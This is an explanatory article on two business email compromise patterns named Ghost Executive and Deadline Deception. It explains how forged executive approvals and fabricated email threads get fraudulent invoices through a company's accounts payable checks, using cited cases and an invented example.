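# Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception: the two payment fraud threats Trustmi named in July 2026

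## The announcement and the payment process it concerns

At the end of July 2026, Trustmi, a New York company that sells software to combat payment fraud, introduced the names Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception for two patterns of fraud against companies that pay invoices. In Ghost Executive, a fraudster forges a senior leader's approval, in an email conversation or on a document, so that a payment looks already decided. In Deadline Deception, a fraudster combines forged paperwork with a false deadline, such as an overdue notice or a demand for payment by the end of the day, so that an employee pays before finishing the usual checks.

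SecurityInfoWatch, a trade outlet for the security industry, reported the announcement on July 30. No release or full report by Trustmi has surfaced, so the definitions, counts and chief executive's remarks all come from this one article. According to the article, Trustmi analyzed 597 payment fraud attempts from the first half of 2026, compared with 119 from the same months of 2025, and tracked nine attack patterns, each a combination of techniques. The article includes no victims' names, sums of money or sample messages, so outsiders cannot check how Trustmi classified any particular attempt as Ghost Executive or Deadline Deception.

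Shai Gabay, Trustmi's chief executive, said the change was in how payment fraud is presented. He said it now arrives with "a paper trail, an approval history and a reason not to ask questions". Microsoft (2026) provided some outside evidence for this in September, when it described a campaign of more than a million scam emails. The senders posed as the chief executives of the companies they wrote to and asked accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. They included a forwarded conversation between the executive and a supplier below the request, and added a fabricated invoice. Microsoft's account confirms that fraudsters use the technique, but it can't be used to check Trustmi's count.

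On August 4, Smarttech247, a security company that sells email protection, published *Ghost Executive* (2026), an article that uses one of Trustmi's two names without mentioning Trustmi. It applies the name to anyone who poses as an executive, a lawyer or a known supplier to get a payment authorized or rerouted, a definition that covers a large part of all email payment fraud. The article says that "by some estimates" such attacks make up around 40% of payment fraud attempts. Trustmi had put its own, narrower category at just over four in ten. The estimate is probably Trustmi's, and if so, within a week it had been applied to a much broader category than the one Trustmi counted. Trustmi's narrower sense is more useful because it separates a forged decision from a plain order to pay.

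### Trustmi

Gabay and Eli Ben Nun, the chief technology officer, founded Trustmi in Tel Aviv in 2021. Most public information about its origins comes from *How Trustmi uses AI to make sure every dollar goes where* (2026), a profile by Insight Partners, which discloses that it is an investor. Gabay spent eight years in cybersecurity for the Israeli military and later ran information security at a bank, where he saw corporate customers lose money to payment fraud. He met Ben Nun in 2018 at Cynet, a security startup. Before building a product, the two interviewed 150 chief financial officers in the United States. They raised $4 million in seed money and another $17 million in 2023, when the company launched globally from New York. Its other named backer is the investment firm Cyberstarts.

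The software connects to a customer's email, purchasing, accounting and banking systems and rates each payment green, yellow or red before the money leaves. Customers include Takeda, Colgate-Palmolive, Mohawk and monday.com.

In a March release carried in Financial IT, *Trustmi Expands AI-Driven Platform to Stop Payment Fraud Before Money Moves* (2026), Trustmi claimed to protect over $240 billion in payments a year, and to have prevented $1 billion in fraud and $5 billion in human errors to date. Five-sixths of the claimed savings therefore come from mistakes, such as duplicate invoices, rather than fraud. Nacha's partner listing, *Trustmi* (2026), instead attributes the combined $6 billion to 2025 alone. Neither text explains how Trustmi decides that a loss would have happened without it.

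Nacha, which governs the US bank-to-bank payment network ACH, made Trustmi a "Preferred Partner" in May 2026. That status is weaker evidence of effectiveness than it may sound, because Nacha's release on the partnership describes the program as open to any technology provider whose products fit its strategy for the network, and mentions no test of how much fraud those products stop.

Trustmi sells protection against the fraud it describes, and the timing of the announcement fits that business. On August 4, five days after the article about the two names, the company launched an "AI Investigation Agent". *Trustmi launches AI investigation agent for B2B fraud* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the tool gathers evidence about a suspicious payment from emails, documents, vendor records and financial systems into one incident record. Gabay had made the case for such a tool in the July announcement, arguing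 that checking an email, a document or a payment instruction in isolation "is no longer enough". Trustmi benefits when fraud categories are broad and growth is steep. That doesn't make its figures false, but they need to be compared with measurements by others.

### How a company pays an invoice

Accounts payable is the staff and process a company uses to check and pay its suppliers' invoices. In an invented example, a food manufacturer makes an entirely genuine purchase of six pumps from a new supplier, Corriden Pumps, at $8,000 each, or $48,000 in total.

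Before anyone can pay Corriden, a clerk in accounts payable has to create a vendor record, which holds the supplier's name, address, contacts and bank account. Corriden emails a W-9, the US tax form on which a supplier gives its legal name and taxpayer number, and a bank letter, in which its bank states on letterhead that a certain account belongs to Corriden. The clerk copies the account number into the record, and every payment to Corriden goes to that account until someone changes the record. Such changes are routine. Cindy Manos, chief financial officer of JLJ & Associates, a Trustmi customer, said in a release by Trustmi (2026) that across her company's many subcontractors "banking details change, new relationships get onboarded, and payments move fast".

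The plant manager asks for the pumps, and the purchasing department issues a purchase order, a numbered document that commits the company to buy six pumps at the agreed price. The order is useful as a control because the buyer writes it in its own system before any invoice exists.

The pumps arrive and the warehouse records six of them. Corriden then emails its invoice for $48,000, with the order number, its bank details and a due date 30 days away. If the manufacturer had paid late, Corriden would have sent a reminder, perhaps a sharp one. Clerks routinely handle deadlines and overdue notices.

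The next step is matching. The clerk, or more often the accounting software, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse record, and the invoice passes if the supplier, quantity and price agree. Many invoices can't be checked this way, because legal advice, consultancy and software subscriptions often come without a purchase order and leave no warehouse record. For these invoices, the company relies almost entirely on approval, the step that follows.

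The manufacturer's rules require the plant manager to approve any invoice for the plant and the finance director to approve anything above $25,000. Both approve this one. In some companies they would click a button in the accounting system; in others they would reply "approved" to an email. The clerk treats the two as equivalent, although the click requires a login and the email is only text with a name on it.

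Finally, the clerk adds the invoice to a batch of payments, a second employee releases the batch, and the bank sends $48,000 over ACH to the account in the vendor record. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* recommends this two-person arrangement for online payments and for adding or changing payment details. The arrangement is less useful if the second person reads only the same record and emails as the clerk, because they will tend to reach the same conclusion.

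| Step | What the clerk sees | What the clerk takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor set-up | A W-9 and a bank letter, attached to an email | That Corriden sent them and owns the account |
| Purchase order | A numbered order in the company's own system | That the colleague who placed it had the authority to buy |
| Invoice | A document with an amount, a due date and bank details | That Corriden issued it and that the debt is real |
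| Matching | Three records that agree on six pumps and $48,000 | That the warehouse counted real goods from this supplier |
| Approval | A click in the system, or an email | That the named executive gave it, for this invoice |
| Payment | An approved invoice and a stored account number | That every earlier step was sound |

A department that pays hundreds of invoices a month cannot investigate each one from scratch, so the clerk may never have spoken to anyone at Corriden, at its bank or in the finance director's office. Ghost Executive exploits the clerk's trust in an approval, while Deadline Deception leaves the clerk less time for all the other checks.

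Training does not seem to fill the gap. CRMXchange's *Trustmi Survey Employees are Confident They Can Spot Payment Fraud* reports a poll of 1,000 US employees who work with invoices, vendor messages or payment approvals. In the poll, 61% said their employer rarely or never trained them about fraud, and 34% wanted a better view of changes to vendors or payments. The poll is Trustmi's own, and the company has a commercial interest in the topic.

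### Business email compromise and its older forms

Both patterns Trustmi named are types of business email compromise (BEC), fraud in which someone poses by email as a trusted person or firm to obtain a payment or data. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 BEC losses at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud among the crime types it tracks.

The word "compromise" suggests that a fraudster has broken into an email account, and the FBI's early definition required this. In 2016 IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise* defined the fraud as one that criminals carry out by compromising legitimate accounts, although the same notice also described accounts as "spoofed or hacked". Spoofing an account means faking the sender's address without entering the mailbox. By 2024 IC3's *Business Email Compromise* defined the fraud as one frequently, but not always, carried out through a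 break-in. Nacha (2026), citing a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, reports that 85% of organizations received spoofed emails in 2025, and that more than half of respondents saw messages from domains a letter or two away from a genuine one.

Three older forms of BEC matter for what follows:

- **CEO fraud:** a supposed executive directly orders an employee to pay. In the version that IC3 described in 2016, the request goes to the colleague who normally handles transfers, or sometimes straight to the company's bank.
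- **Vendor impersonation:** the fraudster poses as a supplier and has the buyer pay an invoice into a different account. IC3 also recorded the names "supplier swindle" and "bogus invoice scheme" for it.
- **Thread hijacking:** the fraudster replies within a real email conversation, from a compromised or imitated account, and so inherits the trust that the correspondents have built up.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, described a case close to thread hijacking. An executive at a transportation company entered a password on a fake Microsoft 365 login page. The attackers then searched the executive's mailbox for old messages about invoices and copied and altered some of them. One of the company's customers sent the fraudsters a large payment. This method required access to a mailbox with genuine correspondence, which a fraudster who invents the whole conversation, as in many Ghost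 Executive attempts, does not need.

Ghost Executive also differs from CEO fraud in what the employee has to do. In CEO fraud, a supposed order from the chief executive to wire money at once requires the clerk to bypass the normal process, and a careful clerk may hesitate. With a forged approval, the clerk can believe that the process is complete. Corriden's real invoice reached the payment stage with an approval attached, and a forged one can look the same.

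The FBI's descriptions of such fraud have included time pressure for a decade. Its 2016 notice covered people who called or wrote posing as lawyers on confidential or urgent business, and who might make contact at the end of the working day or week, when international financial institutions were about to close. In Deadline Deception, the urgency comes with an invoice or a final demand, documents that accounts payable expects to receive.

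## How a forged payment request is put together

A forged request has to pass through the same steps as a real one, so the fraudster supplies what each step normally requires. The typical attack Trustmi describes, as SecurityInfoWatch reported it, has six elements. The fraudster picks an employee in finance or accounts payable, presents a false vendor identity, and backs it with documents such as an invoice, a W-9 or a bank letter. The fraudster then adds a forged executive approval or email history, gives a reason to hurry, and ends with an instruction to pay. The article gives no count of attempts that contained all six, so the sequence is best read as a composite.

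Suppose the clerk who handled the genuine $48,000 pump purchase receives another bill for $48,000, from Tarrowby Advisory, for a review of energy use at the plant. Tarrowby doesn't exist, and nobody at the food manufacturer has ordered a review.

### From the choice of employee to the instruction to pay

The plant manager would know at once that no consultants had visited, but the clerk wouldn't, because clerks routinely pay for other people's purchases and see nothing odd in a new supplier. The bill has reached the right department, so the clerk wouldn't catch the fraud by checking only that. Gabay told Insight Partners that the people with access to the funds are "the easiest route" for attackers.

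The false vendor identity has to pass the set-up check, so Tarrowby's email provides everything the clerk needs to fill in a vendor record. Because Tarrowby is a new supplier, the company has no earlier account number to compare with the one in the email, as it would if the fraudster had posed as Corriden.

Fraudsters also impersonate large companies. In the August campaign that Microsoft described, the supposed supplier was ServiceNow, a business software company. The senders had registered a lookalike domain on July 31, three days before the first emails. A clerk who looked up ServiceNow would have confirmed that the company exists, but not that it sent the request.

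The W-9 and the bank letter meet the requirement to have certain papers on file. Suppliers fill in their own W-9s, so a complete form shows only that someone completed it. The bank letter looks stronger because it seems to come from a third party, but the clerk received it from Tarrowby, not the bank. In one set of attacks, Sublime Security, an email security company, found a recycled W-9 whose PDF revision history contained traces of other scams. A clerk who opens such a form sees only the latest version.

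Matching normally stops a bill for something nobody ordered. But consulting invoices like Tarrowby's often aren't matched, so the clerk goes straight to approval.

The manufacturer requires both the plant manager and the finance director to approve a sum this large. Below Tarrowby's message is what looks like an email exchange in which both agree to the fee. The names are right, but the clerk can't tell from the text who wrote the emails. If the company accepts only approvals entered in its accounting system, the clerk will look there and find none. If it also accepts approvals by email, the payment will appear to have both.

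Tarrowby's email includes an overdue notice, which makes the payment seem urgent. The urgency gives the clerk a reason to put off the phone call that might have settled whether the request was genuine, though it doesn't satisfy any check itself.

The request ends with an instruction to pay $48,000 by bank transfer. The second employee, who releases the batch, checks the payment against the vendor record. The account numbers match because the clerk copied both from the forged bank letter. The account is real, so the bank can carry out the transfer.

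Both $48,000 payments reach the bank with the paperwork the clerk expects. For the pumps, the manufacturer wrote its own purchase order before any invoice existed, and its own warehouse counted the delivery. Everything in the Tarrowby file traces back to one sender, so the agreement between its documents is weak evidence that the request is genuine.

The example only partly supports Gabay's argument that companies should stop checking each item in isolation. If the fraudster had been careful, comparing Tarrowby's papers with each other would have revealed nothing. The clerk needs evidence the fraudster didn't supply, such as a purchase order or direct confirmation from the plant manager.

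### A fabricated thread with a fake invoice

Trustmi counted 193 attempts that combined a fake invoice with a fabricated thread (an invented email conversation). This was the most common pattern, making up just under a third of the 597 attempts.

The invoice and the thread each supply what the other lacks. The invoice gives the clerk an amount and an account to pay, but an unexpected invoice raises the question of who ordered the work. The thread supplies an answer before the clerk has to ask. Without the invoice, accounts payable would have nothing to process. A thread that includes a senior leader's approval also fits Trustmi's definition of Ghost Executive, although the published figures don't show how many of the 193 included one.

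The emails Microsoft described had this structure. From top to bottom, they contained the executive's brief approval, an itemized invoice, and two short messages to and from ServiceNow's supposed president.

Microsoft also listed mistakes in the forged emails. The supposedly forwarded messages lacked the header details found in real ones and weren't indented as earlier messages usually are. The story was also inconsistent, because the executive had asked the supplier in the older exchange to send the invoice directly to accounts payable, yet it arrived under the executive's name. Across samples, the invoice number and the story stayed largely the same while the company details changed. A provider that handles mail for many companies could notice this repetition, though a single recipient couldn't.

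Forged requests were put together the same way a year earlier. *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads* (Mendahun, 2025) describes a campaign detected by Mimecast, an email security company whose product now connects to Trustmi's. The fabricated threads usually began with a supplier's invoice, followed by an executive's confirmation and an urgent instruction to pay, and they contained the names of real employees. Invoices for general professional services were for roughly $4,850 to $10,000, while those in LinkedIn's name were for about $12,000 to $80,000, and those in the name of ZoomInfo, a business data company, were for about $50,000 to $90,000. The senders apparently thought a known brand would make a larger bill plausible.

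Trustmi also reported that seven of its nine attack patterns included a fake invoice. The share of attempts with an invoice may be different, because a pattern with a handful of attempts counts as much as the one with 193. The article doesn't identify the two patterns without an invoice. It makes sense that most patterns used fake invoices, because accounts payable normally acts on invoices.

### Why email filters find little

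Email filters are good at recognizing malicious software, links to harmful sites and senders who fake their address. A forged payment request may contain none of these. The harmful part can be a bank account number, which looks like any other.

IRONSCALES, which sells email protection, analyzed a message that almost certainly belongs to the campaign Microsoft described, since the same two fraudulent domains appear in both accounts. The message went to a senior accountant at a home-services group and included a ServiceNow invoice for $49,465.90, but had no attachment. Its only links led to Microsoft safety pages, and Microsoft's software had added them as part of a warning about a first-time sender.

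The message also passed every authentication check. A receiving server uses these checks to confirm that the sending domain authorized the server a message came through. Here the domain belonged to an unrelated organization, and the message went out through that organization's genuine mailing service. IRONSCALES could not establish how the fraudsters were able to use it. The checks were correct about the message's route, but they don't cover whether the executive named in the message had approved anything.

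Microsoft's filter classed the message as not spam and delivered it to the inbox, where the first-contact warning was the only visible sign of a problem. IRONSCALES's analysis of the wording also found nothing suspicious, but its software flagged the message with 89% confidence because of reports from other users and because the executive's name appeared with an address at the wrong domain. So a filter can still detect such a message, but it has to compare the sender's name with the address. Microsoft says its software detects invoice scams of this kind and removes some of them after delivery.

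Two details in the invoice could have exposed it. It was dated 29 days before the supplier's supposed web domain was registered, and the account was at a US consumer neobank, an online bank where a large software company would be unlikely to collect nearly $50,000. To notice these problems, the clerk would have had to look up the domain's registration date and the bank the routing number belonged to, even though the line items added up to the cent and the sender's address was ServiceNow's real one.

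### Trustmi's earlier analysis of 260 attacks

Ben Nun, Trustmi's chief technology officer, led the company's analysis of 260 payment fraud attacks before the July announcement. SecureWorld, which runs security conferences, summarized the results in an advertisement for a webcast with him. According to the summary, 85% of the attacks began with email and went undetected.

The advertisement doesn't say whether the email filter, the employee who read the message, or both failed to detect the attacks. The sample probably also overrepresents attacks that filters missed, because Trustmi's software follows payments through a company's later steps and may never count a message that a filter has already blocked. The 85% figure therefore can't be used as a failure rate for email filters. It is consistent with the IRONSCALES case, in which a request with no malicious file or link reached an accountant's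 inbox.

In the March release carried in Financial IT, Trustmi stated that 59% of attacks combined several coordinated tactics. The release attributes this figure to Trustmi's *2026 Payment Fraud Benchmark Report* and doesn't mention the 260 attacks, but the two figures probably have the same source. Invoice Gini's *Fraud is Now 'Pre-Approved'*, a marketing post for an invoicing app, credits the 260 attacks and the 85% to a 2026 Trustmi report and repeats a statistic about daily AI attacks that also appears in the March release. If the figures do share a source, about four in ten of the 260 attacks relied on a single tactic, and the six-part sequence describes the more elaborate cases better than the average one.

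None of the three texts gives the period for the 260 attacks. These attacks may overlap with the 119 attempts from early 2025, the 597 from early 2026, or both, so placing 260 between the other two numbers to show a rising trend would be guesswork.

The finding about bank accounts matters more for defenders. SecureWorld's summary mentions "legitimate bank accounts", and Invoice Gini describes the receiving accounts as active and verifiable. A fraudster can control an account that is legitimate in this sense, open and held at a real bank. A check that the account exists would therefore pass, and the manufacturer's payment to Tarrowby would go through. The company needs to know whether the account belongs to the supplier it means to pay. Invoice Gini adds that banks approved 90% of the fraudulent transactions, but the post is second-hand and does not specify whether this means completed payments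 or accounts that passed validation.

### A fraud built on stolen correspondence

In the cases described so far, the fraudsters made up the conversation. In the transportation company's case, which KrebsOnSecurity reported in July 2025, they altered copies of real invoice messages from an executive's mailbox. Within a few hours of stealing the password, they had a lookalike of the company's domain, which they used to send the altered copies to customers and partners. One customer is known to have paid, losing a six-figure sum.

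The account of the theft comes from one anonymous employee, but public records link the email address used to register the lookalike domain to at least 240 domains registered in 2024 or 2025, nearly all of them imitating aerospace and transportation companies. KrebsOnSecurity followed shared contact details to a network of hundreds of fraudsters based in Nigeria, which the security company Palo Alto Networks named SilverTerrier. Members often register domains for one another, so the contact details are stronger evidence of the network's involvement than of any particular person's.

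Stolen correspondence is harder for the receiving company to dispute than a fabricated thread. The customer in this case had a real relationship with the transportation company and could have found real earlier invoices in its own files. No such records support a fabricated thread. If the manufacturer's clerk asks the finance director about Tarrowby, the director can say the conversation never took place, and a search of the director's mailbox will confirm it.

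A stolen password gives defenders another chance to catch the fraud, because a security team can notice an unfamiliar login to an executive's account. But that team works for the supplier, not the customer who is about to pay. A fabricated thread may not involve a break-in at all, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had compromised the organizations named in the August emails. Fraudsters who don't need to enter a mailbox first can also write to far more companies, which helps explain how that campaign reached more than a million emails in three days.

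An intruder who stays inside the supplier's mailbox doesn't need a lookalike domain. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) published a case from its 2026 survey of payment fraud in which a fraudster got into a supplier's email account and used it to ask a customer to update the supplier's bank details. The address was genuine, the documents looked valid and the request followed the customer's procedure, so the customer initiated the payment, but the receiving bank rejected it.

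## Ghost Executive: a forged approval by a senior leader

Trustmi defines Ghost Executive as a senior leader's forged approval, used to make a payment look already decided. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the approval can appear in a fake email conversation, as in the Tarrowby example, or on a fraudulent financial document, where it might be a forged signature.

Trustmi counted about 255 such attempts in the first half of 2026, or 43% of the 597. The most common of its nine attack patterns had 193 attempts, so Ghost Executive must span at least two of them. Common variants combined "AI executive impersonation" with a fabricated thread or a fake invoice. Trustmi didn't define that phrase, which could mean anything from an email drafted with a chatbot to a cloned voice. It also didn't say how many of the 255 involved conversations and how many involved documents.

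### Two forged approvals

In one case that IRONSCALES analyzed, the accounts payable mailbox at a regional convenience store chain received a one-line request to pay an overdue invoice that day. Below it was an email conversation four layers deep, in which the chain's chief executive appeared to tell the supplier, "I have reviewed the details and will forward this for payment." The invoice was for £11,400, itemized as 72 hours of implementation work. The subject line began with "Re:", but the mailbox contained no earlier message in the conversation. The supposed supplier's domain imitated a real consultancy's and was less than a day old.

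IRONSCALES argues that the approval was the core of this attack. Accounts payable staff learn to ask who authorized a payment, and the message already included the answer. The sum was also small enough to go through without more senior review.

A forged approval can also explain away an unusual detail. In another case from IRONSCALES, an invoice for leadership coaching that the chief executive of a senior-care company had supposedly received went to one named controller instead of a shared mailbox for invoices. The controller might well have phoned someone to ask why, but in the conversation below the invoice, the chief executive seemed to tell the coach to use that address because payment would be faster.

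The message was sent under the invented coach's name, and the chief executive appeared only in the quoted text, so software that compares senders' names with a list of a company's executives would find no match. IRONSCALES's software caught the message for other reasons, including a first-time sender and a reply address unrelated to anyone in the story.

### How it differs from CEO fraud

Europol's *CEO/Business Email Compromise (BEC) Fraud*, a warning sheet for companies, describes CEO fraud as someone posing as a senior manager, demanding an urgent payment and asking the employee "not to follow the regular authorisation procedures". In Ghost Executive, the fraudster forges evidence that colleagues have already followed those procedures. Both frauds can involve a fake invoice, since Europol's definition of CEO fraud includes paying one.

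Training staff to refuse exceptions doesn't stop fraud that uses a forged approval, because the payment doesn't require an exception. Even a clerk who insists on reading the approval first will pay Tarrowby.

A clerk who receives a payment order from the chief executive needs to check that the chief executive really sent it. With a forged approval, the sender may openly write as a supplier, so the clerk needs to check instead whether the finance director really agreed to the fee. Checking the sender's address helps to detect a forged order but may not help to detect a forged approval. In the coaching case, the email claimed to come from an outside coach, so confirming that it came from outside the company would not have surprised the controller.

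The forged approval is easier to expose than an order because the clerk can ask the finance director to confirm it from memory or find it in their mailbox. An order has no earlier record to look for, because it first appears in the email the clerk receives.

### The $95,000 invoice at BlitzMetrics

*How Scammers Impersonated Me to Steal $95,000* is Dennis Yu's first-hand account of an attempt to defraud BlitzMetrics, a digital marketing company, by posing as its chief executive. On March 2, 2026, the accounting team received an invoice from a "billing team lead" at VertexOne Solutions. The invoice was for $190,000 of services, including a feasibility assessment and executive development, with a 50% discount for payment before the project began. A second email, in Yu's name, started with the word "Approved" and told the team to pay the next morning to get the discount.

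BlitzMetrics had never hired VertexOne. The approval came from an address at an unrelated Korean domain, and the invoice listed a Citibank account for payment. Yu calls the episode an attempt and mentions no payment. The invoice was the second fake one aimed at the company, after one for $19,000 in Oracle's name in August 2024.

The discount discouraged checking, because a day's delay would apparently have cost the employer $95,000. With an ordinary overdue notice, a clerk who delays risks a complaint from the supplier. The coaching invoice used the same tactic, offering 20% off for payment before a deadline.

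The two emails also seemed to confirm each other, because one appeared to come from a supplier and the other from the boss, with addresses at different domains. Yu attributes both to the same scammer. Searching BlitzMetrics's files for a contract with VertexOne would have settled the matter, because the scammer could not have added one by email.

Yu's description of the fraud as the "classic CEO impersonation scam" is partly right, because the second email contains an instruction to pay. But the email also reports a decision about the invoice below it, and it contains no request to skip a step. In a company that accepts approvals by email, the message would have completed the procedure. The emails Microsoft described are similar, since the supposed chief executive's message approves the invoice below it.

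Such cases show that the two categories overlap. A workable test is whether an auditor reading the file a month later would find an approval in it. At BlitzMetrics the auditor would have found one, so the attempt fits Ghost Executive better than CEO fraud. If an executive had instead told the clerk to pay now and do the paperwork later, the auditor would have found no approval.

### A secret order from a supposed executive

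Gen's *The NDA Was the Payload* describes a fraud that is harder to classify. Gen, the company behind the Norton and Avast security software, named it Phantom Deal. In June 2026, someone posing as a Gen executive in Dublin messaged a member of Gen's legal team on WhatsApp. A second person, posing as an adviser from the accounting firm PwC, then joined the exchange.

The lawyer received a forged nondisclosure agreement about a confidential acquisition, which required him to keep all communication on WhatsApp and personal email. He then received instructions for one company in the Gen group to send €626,735.45, on behalf of another, to a firm in Hong Kong as an advance on professional fees.

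The lawyer knew the executive and noticed on the first phone call that the voice was wrong. He played along while Gen's researchers gathered evidence. They answered the demand for proof of payment with a fake bank confirmation containing a tracked link. Someone connected to the fraud was still trying to open it long after the transfer should have gone through.

Phantom Deal belongs with CEO fraud rather than Ghost Executive, although it also has a supposed executive and forged documents. Gen doesn't report any forged approval of the payment by someone entitled to give one. Instead, the agreement kept the lawyer away from the finance and treasury colleagues who would normally have been involved.

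The definition of Ghost Executive is useful only if it requires evidence that someone approved the payment itself. A secret acquisition is also a decision made at the top, and the payment follows from it. But if that were enough, nearly all CEO fraud would count, because any executive who orders a payment has implicitly decided on it.

Gen found four more agreements with the same structure, aimed at people in fields such as private equity and mining. It didn't observe the payment stage in those cases, some of which could have included a forged approval.

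Such live orders can succeed. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) reports that a scammer posing as a chief financial officer contacted a multinational's finance director on WhatsApp and told him to join a video conference about a supposed restructuring. The fraud cost more than US$499,000. Police in the two cities traced and withheld the money four days after the first message.

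### An executive's real account

A fraudster may also write from an executive's real mailbox. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam* classifies requests from both spoofed and hacked executive accounts as CEO fraud. Ghost Executive can also cover both, because how the fraudster obtained the executive's name is separate from what the message claims.

Suppose an intruder in the finance director's mailbox replies "approved" to Tarrowby's bill. The director hasn't approved anything, so the approval is as false as one in an invented conversation. Trustmi's phrase "falsified email conversation" doesn't clearly cover a false reply sent from a real account, but such a reply fits the purpose stated in the definition. This version is also harder to expose, because a search of the director's mailbox could find the reply and seem to confirm it. The clerk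 would have to speak to the director to learn that it was false.

A fraud that uses a stolen executive account isn't necessarily a Ghost Executive attack, however. In the case that KrebsOnSecurity reported, intruders used an executive's mailbox at a transportation company to bill its customers. This was vendor impersonation, since the executive worked for the supplier and the report doesn't mention a forged approval by anyone at the customer that paid.

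### An approver who isn't a senior leader

Trustmi's definition requires a senior leader, which excludes some forged approvals that work the same way. IRONSCALES analyzed a message demanding $74,250, sent with an invoice and a W-9 to accounts payable at a healthcare services company. Below the message were three invented replies, including one in which an internal finance approver agreed to release the payment and asked for the paperwork to go to accounts payable. IRONSCALES points out that nobody in the conversation asked the clerk to decide anything.

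IRONSCALES identifies this person only as a finance approver. If the approver was a middle manager, the attempt doesn't fit the definition of Ghost Executive, though the clerk faced the same problem as the clerk at the convenience-store chain.

The definition is too narrow because it covers only senior leaders. Who can approve an invoice depends on the amount and the department. At the food manufacturer, the plant manager alone can approve a $20,000 plant invoice, so a fraudster would need to forge only that manager's approval. The chief executive's name on such a small bill might even look strange.

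Trustmi hasn't said whether its analysts left such cases out. If they did, the 255 attempts understate how often fraudsters in the sample forged an approval of any kind. A company that writes its own rule about forged approvals would do better to apply it whatever the supposed approver's job title.

### What employees say they would trust

In the same June poll that found little training in fraud, Trustmi (2026) asked 1,000 US employees what makes a payment request believable. It released the results on July 15, two weeks before it announced the names Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception.

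In the poll, 81% said they would be likely to assume a payment request was legitimate if it appeared in an existing email thread, including 24% who said very likely. When asked about the biggest signals of trust, 33% named an existing thread, 30% an executive's work email address and 29% references to real company projects, all of which a forged approval can include.

The gap between 81% and 33% probably comes from a difference in the questions. The 81% figure is the share of people who found a thread reassuring when considered on its own, while 33% is the share who named it among their main reasons for trust.

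Trustmi also reports that 78% of respondents thought they could identify a fraudulent payment request. As warning signs, 70% named typos, odd fonts or grammatical errors, but only 22% named unusual urgency and 16% a suspicious invoice. Trustmi calls language errors the respondents' "No. 1 warning sign", though people must have been able to choose several signs, because the release's figures for them add up to well over 100%. The answers suggest that many employees would look first for mistakes that a carefully written approval doesn't contain.

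The poll's 81% figure is weaker evidence about Ghost Executive than it seems. To most people, an "existing thread" probably means a conversation they have taken part in or can find in their mailbox. A fabricated thread is new to the recipient, and the poll doesn't show how many would trust one. Assuming a request is legitimate also doesn't always lead to payment, since a clerk may still match the invoice to a purchase order first. The release leaves out the exact wording of the questions and how Trustmi recruited the respondents.

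*The Hidden Cost of Trust* (Baron, 2025) avoids the problem of stated intentions by reporting real behavior, though it measures how often employees replied to or forwarded emails that impersonated a vendor. It covers more than 1,400 organizations where Abnormal, an email security company, ran its software for a year without blocking anything. When employees read one of these emails, they replied to it or forwarded it about 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the size of the organization. The rate was highest, at 72.3%, in organizations with at least 50,000 employees.

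People may be warier of a false colleague than of a false vendor. In a regional breakdown by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa engaged with 24.7% of the BEC emails they read, the lowest rate of any region. BEC here means emails that impersonate someone inside the company. The same employees were much more likely to engage with emails from false vendors.

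If that difference is general, a fraudster would benefit from writing as the supplier and having the executive appear only in the quoted text, as in the coaching case. Neither set of figures tests this directly. Both count replies and forwards, not payments, and some of those messages may have been questions about whether the request was real.

### An old fraud under a new name

The Ghost Executive technique was at least five years old when Trustmi introduced it as an emerging threat. *Hybrid Executive and Vendor Impersonation Attack Uses Fake Email Chain* (Chouinard, 2022) describes a campaign that Abnormal traced back to June 2021. In more than 20 pairs of emails, someone posing as an executive forwarded a fake message from a vendor, usually a law firm, with an overdue invoice. The invoice was always for $78,010, although the names of the executive and the recipient's company changed.

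Later examples are even closer to Trustmi's definition. Abnormal's *Threat Actor Impersonates Executive and Uses Fabricated Email Thread* (2024) describes an invented conversation in which an executive appears to authorize an ACH payment. In the 2025 campaign that Mendahun described, hidden labels in the emails' code marked one section as the CEO's confirmation, so the forged approval was a standard part of the template. Trustmi had used the idea before naming it. The SecureWorld advertisement for Ben Nun's webcast on the 260 attacks promised to explain how fraudsters make a payment appear "pre-approved".

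Abnormal's *Crimson Kingsnake* (2022) shows most clearly how a forged approval is used to overcome an employee's doubts. The group of that name impersonated real lawyers and debt collectors and sent companies fake bills. When an employee questioned a bill, the group sometimes wrote again as an executive at the employee's company, explained what the bill was for and "authorized" the payment. In the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, the fraudsters included the approval from the start, before the employee could object. Fraudsters in the 2021 campaign had already included the executive in the first email.

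Trustmi gave a new name to an old fraud, but the distinction is still useful. Standard advice on CEO fraud warns staff about urgent, secret orders that bypass procedure, and a clerk who follows that advice could still accept a forged approval. Labels such as "fake billing scam" and "fabricated thread" describe the bill or the conversation, but not the forged approval inside it. A separate name helps accounts payable staff know which piece of evidence to distrust, and it would be worth having even if such fraud weren't growing.

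Trustmi's name is not ideal, though, because "Ghost Executive" suggests an invented person, like a ghost employee on a payroll. The attacker usually forges the approval of a real executive. "Forged approval" would be plainer and would also cover the finance approver at the healthcare company.

### How the name spread

Within days, Smarttech247 was using the name more broadly, which blurs the distinction between a forged order and a forged approval. Its article mentions invented email threads, but in its typical attack the supposed executive asks for secrecy, is too busy to take a call and promises to "sign off on the paperwork afterwards". In the attack Trustmi defined, the executive seems to have signed off already. Smarttech247's definition would also cover Phantom Deal and an ordinary email from a false supplier asking for a change of bank details.

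The name hasn't become standard. In September, Microsoft described a campaign that fits Trustmi's narrower definition well, but called it executive impersonation and invoice fraud.

The Smarttech247 article gives no period or sample for its 40% estimate. If it is Trustmi's figure, the article applied a share of one company's sample to payment fraud in general. The figure would also be too low for Smarttech247's wider definition, even within that sample. The remaining 342 attempts must include many in which someone posed as a supplier, and Smarttech247's definition would add those to the 255. The share would then be well above 43%, and possibly close to all of the attempts.

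## Deadline Deception: forged paperwork with a false deadline

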